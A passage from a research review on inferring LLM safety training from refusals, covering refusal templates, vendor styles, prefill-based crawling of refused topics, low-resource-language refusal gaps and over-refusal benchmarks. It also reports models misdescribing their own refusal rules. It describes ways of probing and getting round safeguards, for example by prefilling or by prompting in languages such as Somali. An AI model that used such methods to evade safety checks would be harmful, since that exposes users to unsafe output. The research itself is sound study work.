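| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Apology | Moral judgement | Mentions its role as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 8 | 94 | 4 | 0 |
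| GPT-5 | 23 | 73 | 40 | 55 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 87 | 4 | 61 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 89 | 40 | 88 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 78 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 92 | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 75 | 4 | 91 | 68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 77 | 25 | 78 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 75 | 61 | 72 | 10 |

GPT-4o has the clearest template. Li and colleagues counted 144 refusals in which it gave no reason, and 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." This sentence makes up about two-thirds of all GPT-4o's refusals in the study. Most of the rest differ only slightly, by adding "but" or, when the user seemed distressed, by opening with a line of sympathy. A filter that returns a stored message would normally send identical text every time, so these small variations suggest that GPT-4o wrote the refusals itself.

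OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have largely stopped apologising when they refuse. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Li and colleagues don't know whether the developers intended this or it was a side effect of training for something else. Not all models changed this way. Llama-3.1 was already refusing without apology in 2024, and Qwen3-32B still apologises most of the time.

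These profiles are stable. In August 2026 the researchers collected new replies from 13 of the models, using 262 prompts, about half of them new. The rates of the features changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so a difference like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 is not due to the choice of prompts.

### Does a bare template mean crude training?

GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused without giving a reason. Li and colleagues note that these models are older than the others in their main comparison, and suggest that the pattern "could be evidence of cruder safety training". Their data allow a partial test of that idea.

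Age alone doesn't explain it. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers tested separately, is older than all three, and its refusals already contained moral judgments of the requests. Refusals from Meta's models, by contrast, seem to have become less explanatory over time. The codebook includes three refusals from Llama 2, released in 2023, each with a fairly long explanation, whereas Llama 3.1, released a year later, usually gave no reason. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but ChatGPT's refusals also seem to have been wordier in 2023, when Reuter and Schulze found "AI language model" among the strongest signs of a refusal.

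GPT-4o used nearly the same wording across its refusals, but it wasn't "crude" in the sense of refusing indiscriminately. It refused every prompt in several categories but only 42% of those on defamation and 20% of those asking for specialised advice.

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B were brief specifically when they refused, whereas a general reward for brevity should have shortened their answers as well. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of replies to 510 harmful prompts. GPT-4o's full answers were on average 13 times as long as its outright refusals. The ratio was about nine for Llama-3-70B and just over two for Claude 3 Opus. A written rule to decline briefly and without lecturing would produce short refusals alongside long answers, and so would raters who disliked being lectured, or a set of example refusals that were all short.

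Reinforcement learning can also turn a common wording into a nearly fixed one. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives each reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model uses one refusal 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first earns a reward higher by 2β. The odds of the first then rise from 1.5 to 1.5 · e², or about 11, and its share rises to 92%. A template found in 92% of refusals may therefore have made up far less of the example data.

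A preference for short refusals explains the evidence better than crude training does, at least for GPT-4o. We can't tell from the wording whether that preference came from a rule, from raters or from the training examples. The explanation may also differ between the two developers, since GPT-4o nearly always apologised and the Llama models never did.

### Manners that belong to a vendor

If developers train for style, models from the same company should resemble each other. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested this by running 60 models from 13 vendors through nine scripted conversations in which a user keeps pushing for four turns. In four of them, the user asks for something the model ought to decline: a doctor's note for a sick day the user didn't take, a reference signed in a former manager's name, fake customer reviews, or a research paragraph that leaves out inconvenient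 results. In the others, the user insists on something false, such as 5 × 9 = 54, or wants encouragement for a bad plan, such as quitting work to day-trade.

Six judge models labelled whether each model held its position or gave way, and marked any of 17 manners in which it did so. A manner counted if at least three judges marked it. Parikh then calculated η², the share of the variation between models that vendor explains. Some of that share would arise by chance, since η² still averaged about 0.16 when Parikh shuffled the vendor names, and it exceeded 0.28 less than 5% of the time.

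In the first three conversations, six of the 17 manners sorted by vendor. Parikh then wrote six new conversations and registered predictions in advance. The last column of the table gives the number of new conversations in which each manner sorted by vendor when Parikh analysed the conversations separately.

| Manner | η², first three | η², six new | Sorted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds and names the user's feeling | 0.59 | 0.48 | 4 of 6 |
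| Holds and warns | 0.55 | 0.65 | 5 of 6 |
| Holds and offers an alternative | 0.43 | 0.39 | 3 of 6 |
| Gives way but warns | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1 of 6 |
| Holds and cites its own rules or nature | 0.52 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0 of 6 |
| Gives way and writes the document | 0.56 | 0.25 (not significant) | 1 of 3 |

The first four manners again sorted by vendor in the new set, three of them in several separate conversations. The last two, which are the most closely tied to refusing, replicated least well. Citing the model's own rules or nature sorted by vendor only when Parikh pooled the three new conversations that call for a refusal (p = 0.043), and writing the document narrowly missed significance even then (p = 0.077).

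The result for offering alternatives also needs careful interpretation, because models that hold their position more often have more chances to offer one. When Parikh counted only the new conversations in which the model held its position, η² for offering alternatives fell to 0.08, no higher than expected by chance. Naming feelings and warning remained above chance in the same check.

Anthropic's models named the user's feeling in 77% of the first conversations, compared with 41% across all the models. OpenAI's models warned less than average and almost never cited their own rules. Google's models cited themselves in 37%, about three times the average. Li, Wang and colleagues found something similar using different prompts and a different codebook. In their study, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role as an AI in 68% of refusals, and no other model went above 10%. Since judges and human coders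 often disagree about what counts as a self-citation, the agreement between the two studies is more convincing than either result alone.

These habits also appear outside refusals. In a conversation with no safety issue, where a parent insisted that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere, models from different vendors also differed in naming feelings and giving warnings. These habits probably come at least partly from training in general tone. An outsider who attributes all of a refusal's wording to safety fine-tuning will therefore overestimate how much the refusal reveals about that fine-tuning.

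A company's refusal style doesn't stay the same for long. Only 4% of GPT-4o's refusals included a moral judgement, compared with 61% of GPT-5.3's. Familiar wording may therefore be better evidence of a model's generation than of which company made it.

### The effect of temperature

Parikh ran every model at temperature 1.0, which matters because temperature changes the wording of refusals more than it changes how often a model refuses. At temperature T, the service raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "I'm" has a 90% chance of starting the reply and ten other tokens have 1% each. At T = 2, the chance of "I'm" falls to 49%. Some services also discard unlikely tokens, which reduces the effect.

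Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how temperature affects the wording of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They started with harmful prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding (temperature zero) and drew 10,190 replies at each higher temperature. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share of refusals with a standard opening such as "I'm sorry, but" fell from 75.8% to 51.1%, while the share of all replies that were refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. At temperature 2, more refusals used wording such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice" or simply advised against the idea.

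The same model's refusals look far more uniform under greedy decoding. Of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I". A researcher who used greedy decoding for one model and temperature 1 for another could find a template in the first and miss one in the second, even if both had the same training. When a closed service hides or fixes the temperature, small differences in the share of refusals that use the most common wording aren't worth interpreting.

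### Borrowed wording

The Daily Dot (2023) reported that in December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok declined to modify malware because doing so "goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Grok told another user to report a problem to OpenAI's support address. Under the codebook's rules, a coder would mark the malware refusal as policy-based, although the policy belonged to a competitor.

The Hindu reported that some users suspected xAI of training Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, denied this on December 9, saying that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. He said the problem was very rare and that future versions wouldn't have it. The Daily Dot reported that many people remained sceptical.

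Babuschkin's account is plausible, but the same sentence could have arisen in other ways. xAI could have deliberately fine-tuned Grok on ChatGPT's replies, or contractors could have used ChatGPT to write the example refusals. If the problem really was rare, an accident is somewhat more likely, because fine-tuning on many unedited ChatGPT refusals would probably have made the phrase common. But the phrase would also be rare if a developer had searched such data for "OpenAI" and deleted most of the matches. If Babuschkin is right, the phrase came from pretraining and can't be used to infer anything about any refusals that xAI wrote itself.

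*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects other cases like Grok's, in which models misidentify themselves. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and iFlytek attributed the resemblance to similar training datasets. Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of the 41 models it tested as black boxes claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. False names and refusal wording can both spread through text that another model wrote.

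Vicuna, for example, is publicly known to be a Llama model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In the 2024 comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, Vicuna and the GPT models both tended to refuse with "I'm sorry, but", while the Llama 3 models often began with "I cannot". One would expect this if Vicuna had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies.

The opening "I'm sorry, but" is weak evidence on its own, since Claude 3 and Qwen2.5 use it too. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio P(wording | borrowed text) / P(wording | no borrowed text). "I'm sorry, but" is an ordinary way to decline in English, so both probabilities are high and the ratio is close to one. Grok had almost no chance of citing OpenAI's policy unless its training data included text about OpenAI, so the ratio in that case is enormous. A wrong company name, an odd phrase or a repeated mistake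 is therefore stronger evidence than hundreds of polite apologies. Even a very large ratio shows only that the text entered training at some stage, since the ratio is just as large for pretraining as for fine-tuning.

### Tracing a model through its weights

With access to the weights, a researcher can trace a model's ancestry without relying on its wording. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, do this with refusal vectors. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and record its internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, at the last token of the prompt. At each layer ℓ they average the activations for each set and take the difference:

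r_ℓ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A model's fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers, rescaled to length one. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, which is 1 when the fingerprints point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

Xu and Sheng compared 76 modified models with the six base families they came from, and matched every one correctly. Quantized versions kept a similarity of at least 0.966 to their base model, and models merged from several others scored between about 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero. Training on a DeepSeek model's outputs weakened the match for one version of Llama-3.1-8B but did not erase it. That version scored 0.53 to 0.63 against other fine-tuned, merged or quantized descendants of the same base.

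This method tests whether one model inherited another's weights, which is a different question from the one the Grok case raised. Separately trained models arrange their internal activations differently, so their refusal vectors have little reason to line up even if both learned from the same refusals. A model that copied ChatGPT's refusals word for word, but had its own weights from the start, would probably look unrelated to ChatGPT by this method, though its refusal templates could reveal the copying.

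The method also requires full access to the weights, which Xu and Sheng call its most significant constraint. They suggest that developers could publish a hash of the fingerprint, with a cryptographic proof that they computed it honestly. Until developers agree to something like that, outsiders can't use the method to study a closed model.

### What a shared template supports

When two closed models share a distinctive refusal template, it is reasonable to conclude that both were trained on some of the same text. That text may have been chatbot transcripts on the web, a public dataset, or synthetic data from an older model, such as the data OpenAI made for GPT-6 Astra with earlier GPT models. One of the two models may also have been trained on the other's output. Release dates can help show which, because a model can't have been trained on the output of one that didn't yet exist.

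Two models can share a refusal template even if their developers used different safety datasets and trained them to refuse different things. GPT-4o's standard refusal is the same as Llama-3.1-70B's with "I'm sorry" in front, and the wording is plain enough that two companies could have arrived at it separately. In the data from Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 20% of the prompts asking for specialised advice, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 80%. GPT-4o refused all the prompts about weapons of mass harm, and Llama-3.1-70B refused two-thirds. Each category had only ten prompts, so the percentages are rough, but a common safety dataset would be an odd explanation for such large gaps in opposite directions.

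## Finding which topics and languages are covered

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B decline in almost the same words but decline different requests, so an outsider also has to find out which topics each model refuses. The outsider can send prompts from a fixed list of categories, ask the model what it refuses, or search without a list, using each refused topic to look for more. A model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Somali, so the outsider has to test different languages too.

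### Fixed lists of categories

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *SORRY-Bench* by merging the categories of ten earlier datasets and splitting up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted nowhere, and they added or divided categories until all four agreed that the list was complete. The old datasets were uneven, with almost three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so the team wrote new prompts until each of the 44 categories had ten, for a total of 440. Some later studies use an earlier version with 45 categories and 450 prompts.

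Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the list. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten prompts, but few categories drew refusals from every model. For example, almost all of the models gave legal advice, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for it. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which most earlier GPT versions had refused, but it refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 permits such advice but forbids erotica. GPT-4o's match with this rule across two neighbouring categories is better evidence of its training than the refusal rate for either one, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the rule.

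*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a much finer list, drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It has four tiers, with four categories at the top and 314 at the bottom. Language models drafted five to ten prompts for each bottom-tier category, and people revised them. GPT-4o then reworded the prompts in uncommon dialects or with an appeal to authority. The finished set has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per bottom-tier category, though many within a category are versions of one another.

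Fine-grained categories show differences that a broad label would hide. Most models refused to write hate speech about age, but many wrote it about gender, occupation or genetic information. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined medical questions more often than legal ones. Some low refusal rates are harder to interpret. One AIR-Bench prompt asks the model to decide whether a bank customer qualifies for a loan, and most models complied. Regulators worry about such automated decisions, but a developer may never have wanted its model to refuse them.

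Every such list reflects the documents it was built from. Zeng and colleagues found that, of the 45 categories in AIR-Bench's third tier, the older benchmarks HarmBench and SALAD-Bench covered 12 and 32 respectively. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out a similar limit in AIR-Bench, whose taxonomy doesn't specify what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks.

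The larger problem for inferring training is that developers also train models to decline harmless requests. Of the 36 topics in Tulu 3's safety data, 20 have little to do with harm, such as questions with false premises and tasks that need input the model can't take. A researcher who tested Tulu 3 only with a list of harms would miss more than half of the topics it was trained to decline.

### What a category without refusals shows

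A model that answers all ten test prompts in a category may still refuse other requests in that category. If it refuses a share q of such requests, the chance of seeing no refusals in n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 26% for n = 10 and 3% for n = 100, so a model could refuse a quarter of the requests in a category and still show no refusals in a ten-prompt test. A bound below 5% requires 59 prompts per category, or about 2,600 for SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and 18,500 for AIR-Bench's 314.

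Some categories will show no refusals by chance. If a model refused 20% of requests in each of the 44 categories, roughly five categories (0.8¹⁰, or about 11%) would show no refusals in ten prompts. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the developer left those topics out. Similarly, if a model refuses all ten prompts in a category, its true refusal rate there is probably above 74%, but not necessarily close to 100%.

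These bounds assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests people could make on the topic. Sending one prompt ten times only tests that prompt, and sending several rewordings of it is not much better. Benchmark prompts also tend to be blatant. A model that answers ten blatant requests about a topic is unlikely to refuse milder ones, so getting no refusals is more informative. Ten refusals out of ten are less informative, because the model may still answer most ordinary questions on the topic.

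### Asking the model

If a model could accurately describe its own rules, much less testing would be needed. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models about each of the 45 categories in the earlier SORRY-Bench, including what they do by default, when they refuse, when they comply, and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules, rules that also depend on framing, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models benchmark prompts in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched the stated rule.

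Llama-3.3-70B's stated rules called for absolute refusal in 80% of the categories, but its behaviour matched its rules only 25% of the time, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment when asked.

Part of this mismatch comes from the test. Mittal's scores include 9,000 reworded versions of the prompts, and rewording cut Llama's refusals from 56% to 19%. Mittal also pressed the models for definite answers, and acknowledges that this may have encouraged absolute claims. Even so, Llama's 56% refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests is too low for it to be refusing absolutely in four categories out of five.

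o4-mini refused 94% of the plain prompts, more than any other model, but for 13 of the 45 categories it gave no usable account of its policy. Asked about hate speech, it replied "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." Mittal counted blocks by Microsoft Azure's filter as refusals, so some of that 94% may not be the model's own behaviour. Still, asking worked worst on the model that refused most.

Models are more accurate about their own refusals when asked about a specific request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested models on 300 requests, with paraphrases of each, covering ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet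 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Gondil separated a model's ability to tell which requests it will refuse from its general tendency to predict refusal. The first, called sensitivity, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Llama's d′ was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama's accuracy was low because it predicted refusal far too often. Even for requests that it almost always answered, Llama's predictions were right only 69% of the time.

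The four models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time, which are the requests where an outsider most needs help. Gondil calls weapons the hardest topic throughout, although GPT-5.2 was least accurate on hate speech (82%) and fraud (84%).

A model can predict its own refusals with high overall accuracy without much self-knowledge. Gondil reports that models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of the likely harmful ones (level 4). If they also answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, a person who predicted refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. That matches Sonnet 4's accuracy and exceeds GPT-5.2's. Having one model predict another's refusals would show how much self-knowledge adds. Predictions also save an outsider little work, because each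 one requires a query that contains the sensitive request and may set off the same filters.

### Searching without a list

The Iterated Prefill Crawler, which exposed the refusals of the 8-bit R1-1776, does not need a list of topics. Rager and colleagues based it on prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The crawler repeats four steps.

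1. It picks a random term from a pool, which at first contains a single generic phrase, and asks the model about it. The prefilled opening commits the model to listing sensitive subjects, and the crawler keeps the first ten, since longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
2. It removes duplicates. After translating Chinese terms into English, it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers set the threshold with the help of 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
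3. It tests each new term. The model writes six requests for help with the term and then receives them as ordinary requests, with no prefilling. If it declines to write or to answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused.
4. It adds the refused terms to the pool and starts again.

At the end, a language model groups the surviving terms into topics, because no single similarity threshold caught all the duplicates.

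The third step makes the results usable as evidence. A prefilled list may contain topics the model would discuss, and the ordinary requests remove many of them. But six requests make a rough test. A term that the model refuses 80% of the time passes 98% of the time, and a term it refuses 20% of the time still passes about 10% of the time. If a crawl tested 500 terms with a 20% refusal rate, about 50 would end up on the list. The outcome also depends on which requests the model writes. Given "fraud", it might write six questions about how to avoid being defrauded and answer them all.

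Rager and colleagues ran a known-answer test on Tulu-3-8B with a budget of 1,000 prompts. For comparison, they asked the model directly, in many phrasings, what it refuses.

| Type of topic in Tulu 3's safety data | Found by asking | Found by the crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Six harm-related categories | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
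| Questions with no settled answer | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 28 of 36 | 30 of 36 |

The paper's abstract gives the crawler's total as 31 topics, but the category table adds up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 in the text (31 topics would give 0.86). The two topics that only the crawler found were subjective questions and requests for kinds of output the model can't produce. A lead of two topics out of 36 is too small to show that the crawler is better, and direct questions needed fewer prompts to reach their total.

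Both methods found every harm-related topic, so all the misses were among the other 20. Neither found requests for a particular style or length, questions nobody can answer, or four kinds of request that treat the model as a person: expressing curiosity, asking for recommendations, sharing a challenge and describing a dream. These topics describe how someone asks more than what they ask about. "Recommendations" looks harmless as an item on a list, and only a full request brings out a refusal. An earlier version of the crawler, which put each term into a simple question, did worse on topics of this kind. Having the model write the requests helped, though not for these six.

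A miss could also mean that Tulu 3's makers included a topic in the data without teaching the model to refuse it reliably. Sending a few dozen requests on each of the six topics would show whether this happened.

### Refused topics that aren't in the data

Recall is |F ∩ T| / |T|, where T is the set of topics in the training data and F is the set the crawler found. Precision is |F ∩ T| / |F|, the share of the crawler's findings that are in the training data. Rager and colleagues report only recall, and a crawler could score well on recall by listing nearly everything. An outsider studying a closed model depends more on precision, because they start with a refused topic and want to know whether the developer trained on it.

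A precision test on Tulu 3 would need the full list of topics found, including those that match none of the 36. The researcher would first confirm each topic with fresh requests, since some will have passed the six-request test by luck. The raw output can also be messy. The published terms from the crawl of DeepSeek-R1-70B include "any possible problems" and a complete refusal sentence that the crawler stored as a topic.

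The researcher would then search the training records for each confirmed topic. The search must go beyond the 36 labels, because Tulu 3's safety data also have a category called "Others", which Rager and colleagues left out of the test as too imprecise. The researcher would need to define a match in advance, and a second person should repeat the matching without knowing the first person's decisions. Any topics still unmatched would be ones that the model refuses without having seen them in its safety data, perhaps because refusal spread from neighbouring topics. These topics would belong in a map of the model's refusals but not in a list of what its safety data cover. Rager and colleagues say that the crawler can't distinguish such spread from deliberate training.

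### What the crawler found in other models

Asking the model directly what it refuses worked almost as well as crawling on Tulu 3 but failed badly on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Its answers covered common harms such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, but left out Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, all of which the crawler found it refused. A researcher who only asked would have missed the most distinctive part of DeepSeek-R1-70B's training. For a closed model, nobody outside the company knows in advance which result to expect.

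The crawls of Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 found no refusals on those political topics. Both models refused incomplete requests and requests about hacking, human trafficking, privacy violations, fraud, weapons, self-harm and sexual content. Llama also refused to give medical advice, while Haiku gave it. Across all the models they crawled, Rager and colleagues found broad agreement on illegal activities and large differences on politics. We can infer little about any one developer's data from agreement on fraud, since almost any safety training would produce it.

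Haiku is the only closed model in the study. The crawler could run on it because Anthropic's API, unlike those of OpenAI, Gemini and Grok, allowed prefilling.

### Languages

Safety training can omit languages as well as topics. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, once in English and once in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English and 7% in Somali. Dahir also sent each model 50 harmless Somali prompts to test how well it could use the language.

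| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear reply in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

When Llama didn't refuse a harmful prompt in Somali, its reply was usually incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language (81 cases) rather than harmful. It gave a helpful reply to only one of the 50 harmless prompts. Llama's Somali was so poor that its 7% refusal rate is weak evidence about what Meta put in the safety data. Gemma's result is stronger evidence because it wrote better Somali than the other models. It complied with ten harmful prompts in Somali, nine of them coherently, and with none in English.

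The size of such a gap depends heavily on how the researcher labels nonsensical replies. Dahir counted them separately as unclear, whereas SORRY-Bench counts any reply that doesn't help with the request as a refusal. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, Llama would have refused 88% of the Somali prompts, and the gap would shrink from 93 points to 12. SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., 2024) reported that, under this rule, Mistral-7B's compliance fell by 28 to 58 points in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi because the model handled those languages poorly. Llama-3-70B, which could use those languages, complied 22 to 34 points more often in them than in English.

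Dahir's study has other weaknesses. One person translated the prompts, checked the judge model's labels and graded the harmless replies. The English prompts came from well-known benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions almost certainly were not, so familiarity could explain part of the gap.

Weak comprehension can't explain everything, though. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open-weight models of similar size in 23 languages, not including Somali. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. The models refused harmful prompts 87.9% of the time in languages with more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

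Aziz and colleagues then examined the models' activations. They used prompts in the ten best-resourced languages to compute a direction from harmless to harmful, like Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way. Harmful and harmless prompts had distinguishable scores even in Yoruba and Khmer, which would not happen if the models couldn't recognise harm in those languages. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. When the researchers added more of the harmfulness direction to the activations, the models often refused again.

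These results are consistent with safety training done mostly in well-resourced languages. The models learned to refuse at the signal strength typical of English or German, and Yoruba produces a weaker signal. The results don't prove this explanation, because the developers haven't published the mix of languages in their safety data, and the signal may be weaker because the models saw little Yoruba in pretraining. Aziz and colleagues also found that the models still didn't refuse some prompts after the signal was strengthened.

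Some newer and larger models behave differently. In 2024, GPT-4o's compliance varied by no more than four points across the five languages that Xie and colleagues tried. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, gave frontier and Korean-optimised models the same harmful requests in English and in Korean, which Aziz and colleagues place in their middle group. Many of the requests used jailbreak tactics such as role-play, and the models gave less harmful content in Korean. When the researchers removed those tactics, the closed models still gave slightly less in Korean, but the open ones gave more. Without that check, both kinds of model would have seemed more cautious in Korean.

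An outsider can't inspect a closed model's activations but can copy Dahir's control. If the model answers harmless prompts well in a language but complies with harmful ones that it refuses in English, its safety training probably didn't carry over to that language. If it handles both kinds of prompts poorly, its refusal rate mainly reflects its command of the language. Equal refusal rates in two languages don't show that the developer did safety training in both, since refusal learned in English can carry over.

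Collecting only one reply per prompt is especially risky in low-resource languages, where *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that replies to the same prompt vary more than in English. It also found that the prompts with the largest gaps between languages tended to concern theft, property crime and weapons more than abstract harms such as discrimination. Ideally, a coverage map would have a separate entry for each topic in each language, but 44 topics in 23 languages make 1,012 entries. Testing each entry with 59 prompts would take nearly 60,000 prompts, before any repeats.

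## Locating the line between refused and answered requests

Suppose two models each refuse 30 of 100 requests about identity documents. One refuses every request that contains "fake" or "forged", including a historian's question about forged passports in the Second World War. The other refuses every request for a document that could deceive someone, whatever the wording. Their refusal rates are the same, but their developers probably trained them differently. To see the difference, an outsider has to find where each model starts refusing and which feature of a request causes the change. That feature may be a word, the topic, the user's apparent intent or how usable the output would be.

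### Building matched prompts

If two prompts differ in only one feature and the model refuses only one of them, that feature probably caused the refusal. Testing two features takes at least four prompts, such as these:

| | Without "fake" | With "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an explanation | How does a letting agent handle a reference? | How does a letting agent handle a fake reference? |
| Asks for something usable | Write a reference from a landlord I never had. | Write a fake reference from a landlord I never had. |

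A model that reacts to the word will refuse both prompts in the right-hand column, while one that reacts to usable output will refuse both in the bottom row. Real results are usually mixed, so the researcher can fit log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bW + cU + dWU, where p is the probability of refusal, W is 1 if the prompt contains the word, and U is 1 if it asks for something usable. The coefficient b measures the effect of the word on requests for an explanation, c the effect of asking for something usable without the word, and d shows whether the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

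Four prompts about landlords test only one request, so the researcher needs dozens of such sets on different subjects. The researcher should send each prompt several times, always in a new conversation, because even a harmless earlier turn can change whether the model answers. Jordan asked Opus 5 for critical opinions about institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The model answered 29% of these questions when they opened the conversation, but only 11% when they followed a neutral question on the same subject.

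Some features vary by degree. A question about a medicine, for example, could move in steps from how the drug works to an exact dose for a named person. The refusal probability at step x is roughly p(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)). The boundary, where p is one half, lies at x = −a/b, and b measures how steeply p changes there. If a model refuses 10% of the time at step 1 and 90% at step 3, b is about 2.2 and the boundary lies at step 2. Plotting each request separately helps because an average over many requests can look gradual even if each one flips sharply at a different step.

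Dahir compared refusals of the English and Somali prompts using an exact McNemar test, which counts only the pairs in which the model refused one version and answered the other. If the model refused the same language in all n of these pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2 · (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. A pair counts only once, however often the researcher repeats it.

Jordan ran two matched comparisons. The first used 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A language model rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Of the 265 rewrites, 263 drew no refusal in four tries each, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting made no difference. The second comparison used 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Haiku 4.5 refused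 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of those that would help the requester, so the beneficiary had no measurable effect.

Rewriting the requests also changed their words, which could partly explain the first result. Jordan notes that nobody has yet run a control that rewords the requests but still asks for something usable. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) controls more tightly for format, with 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. Each set has one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable counterpart to each.

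### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark for over-refusal. XSTest has ten categories of hand-written prompts, 250 in total, that are safe but look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

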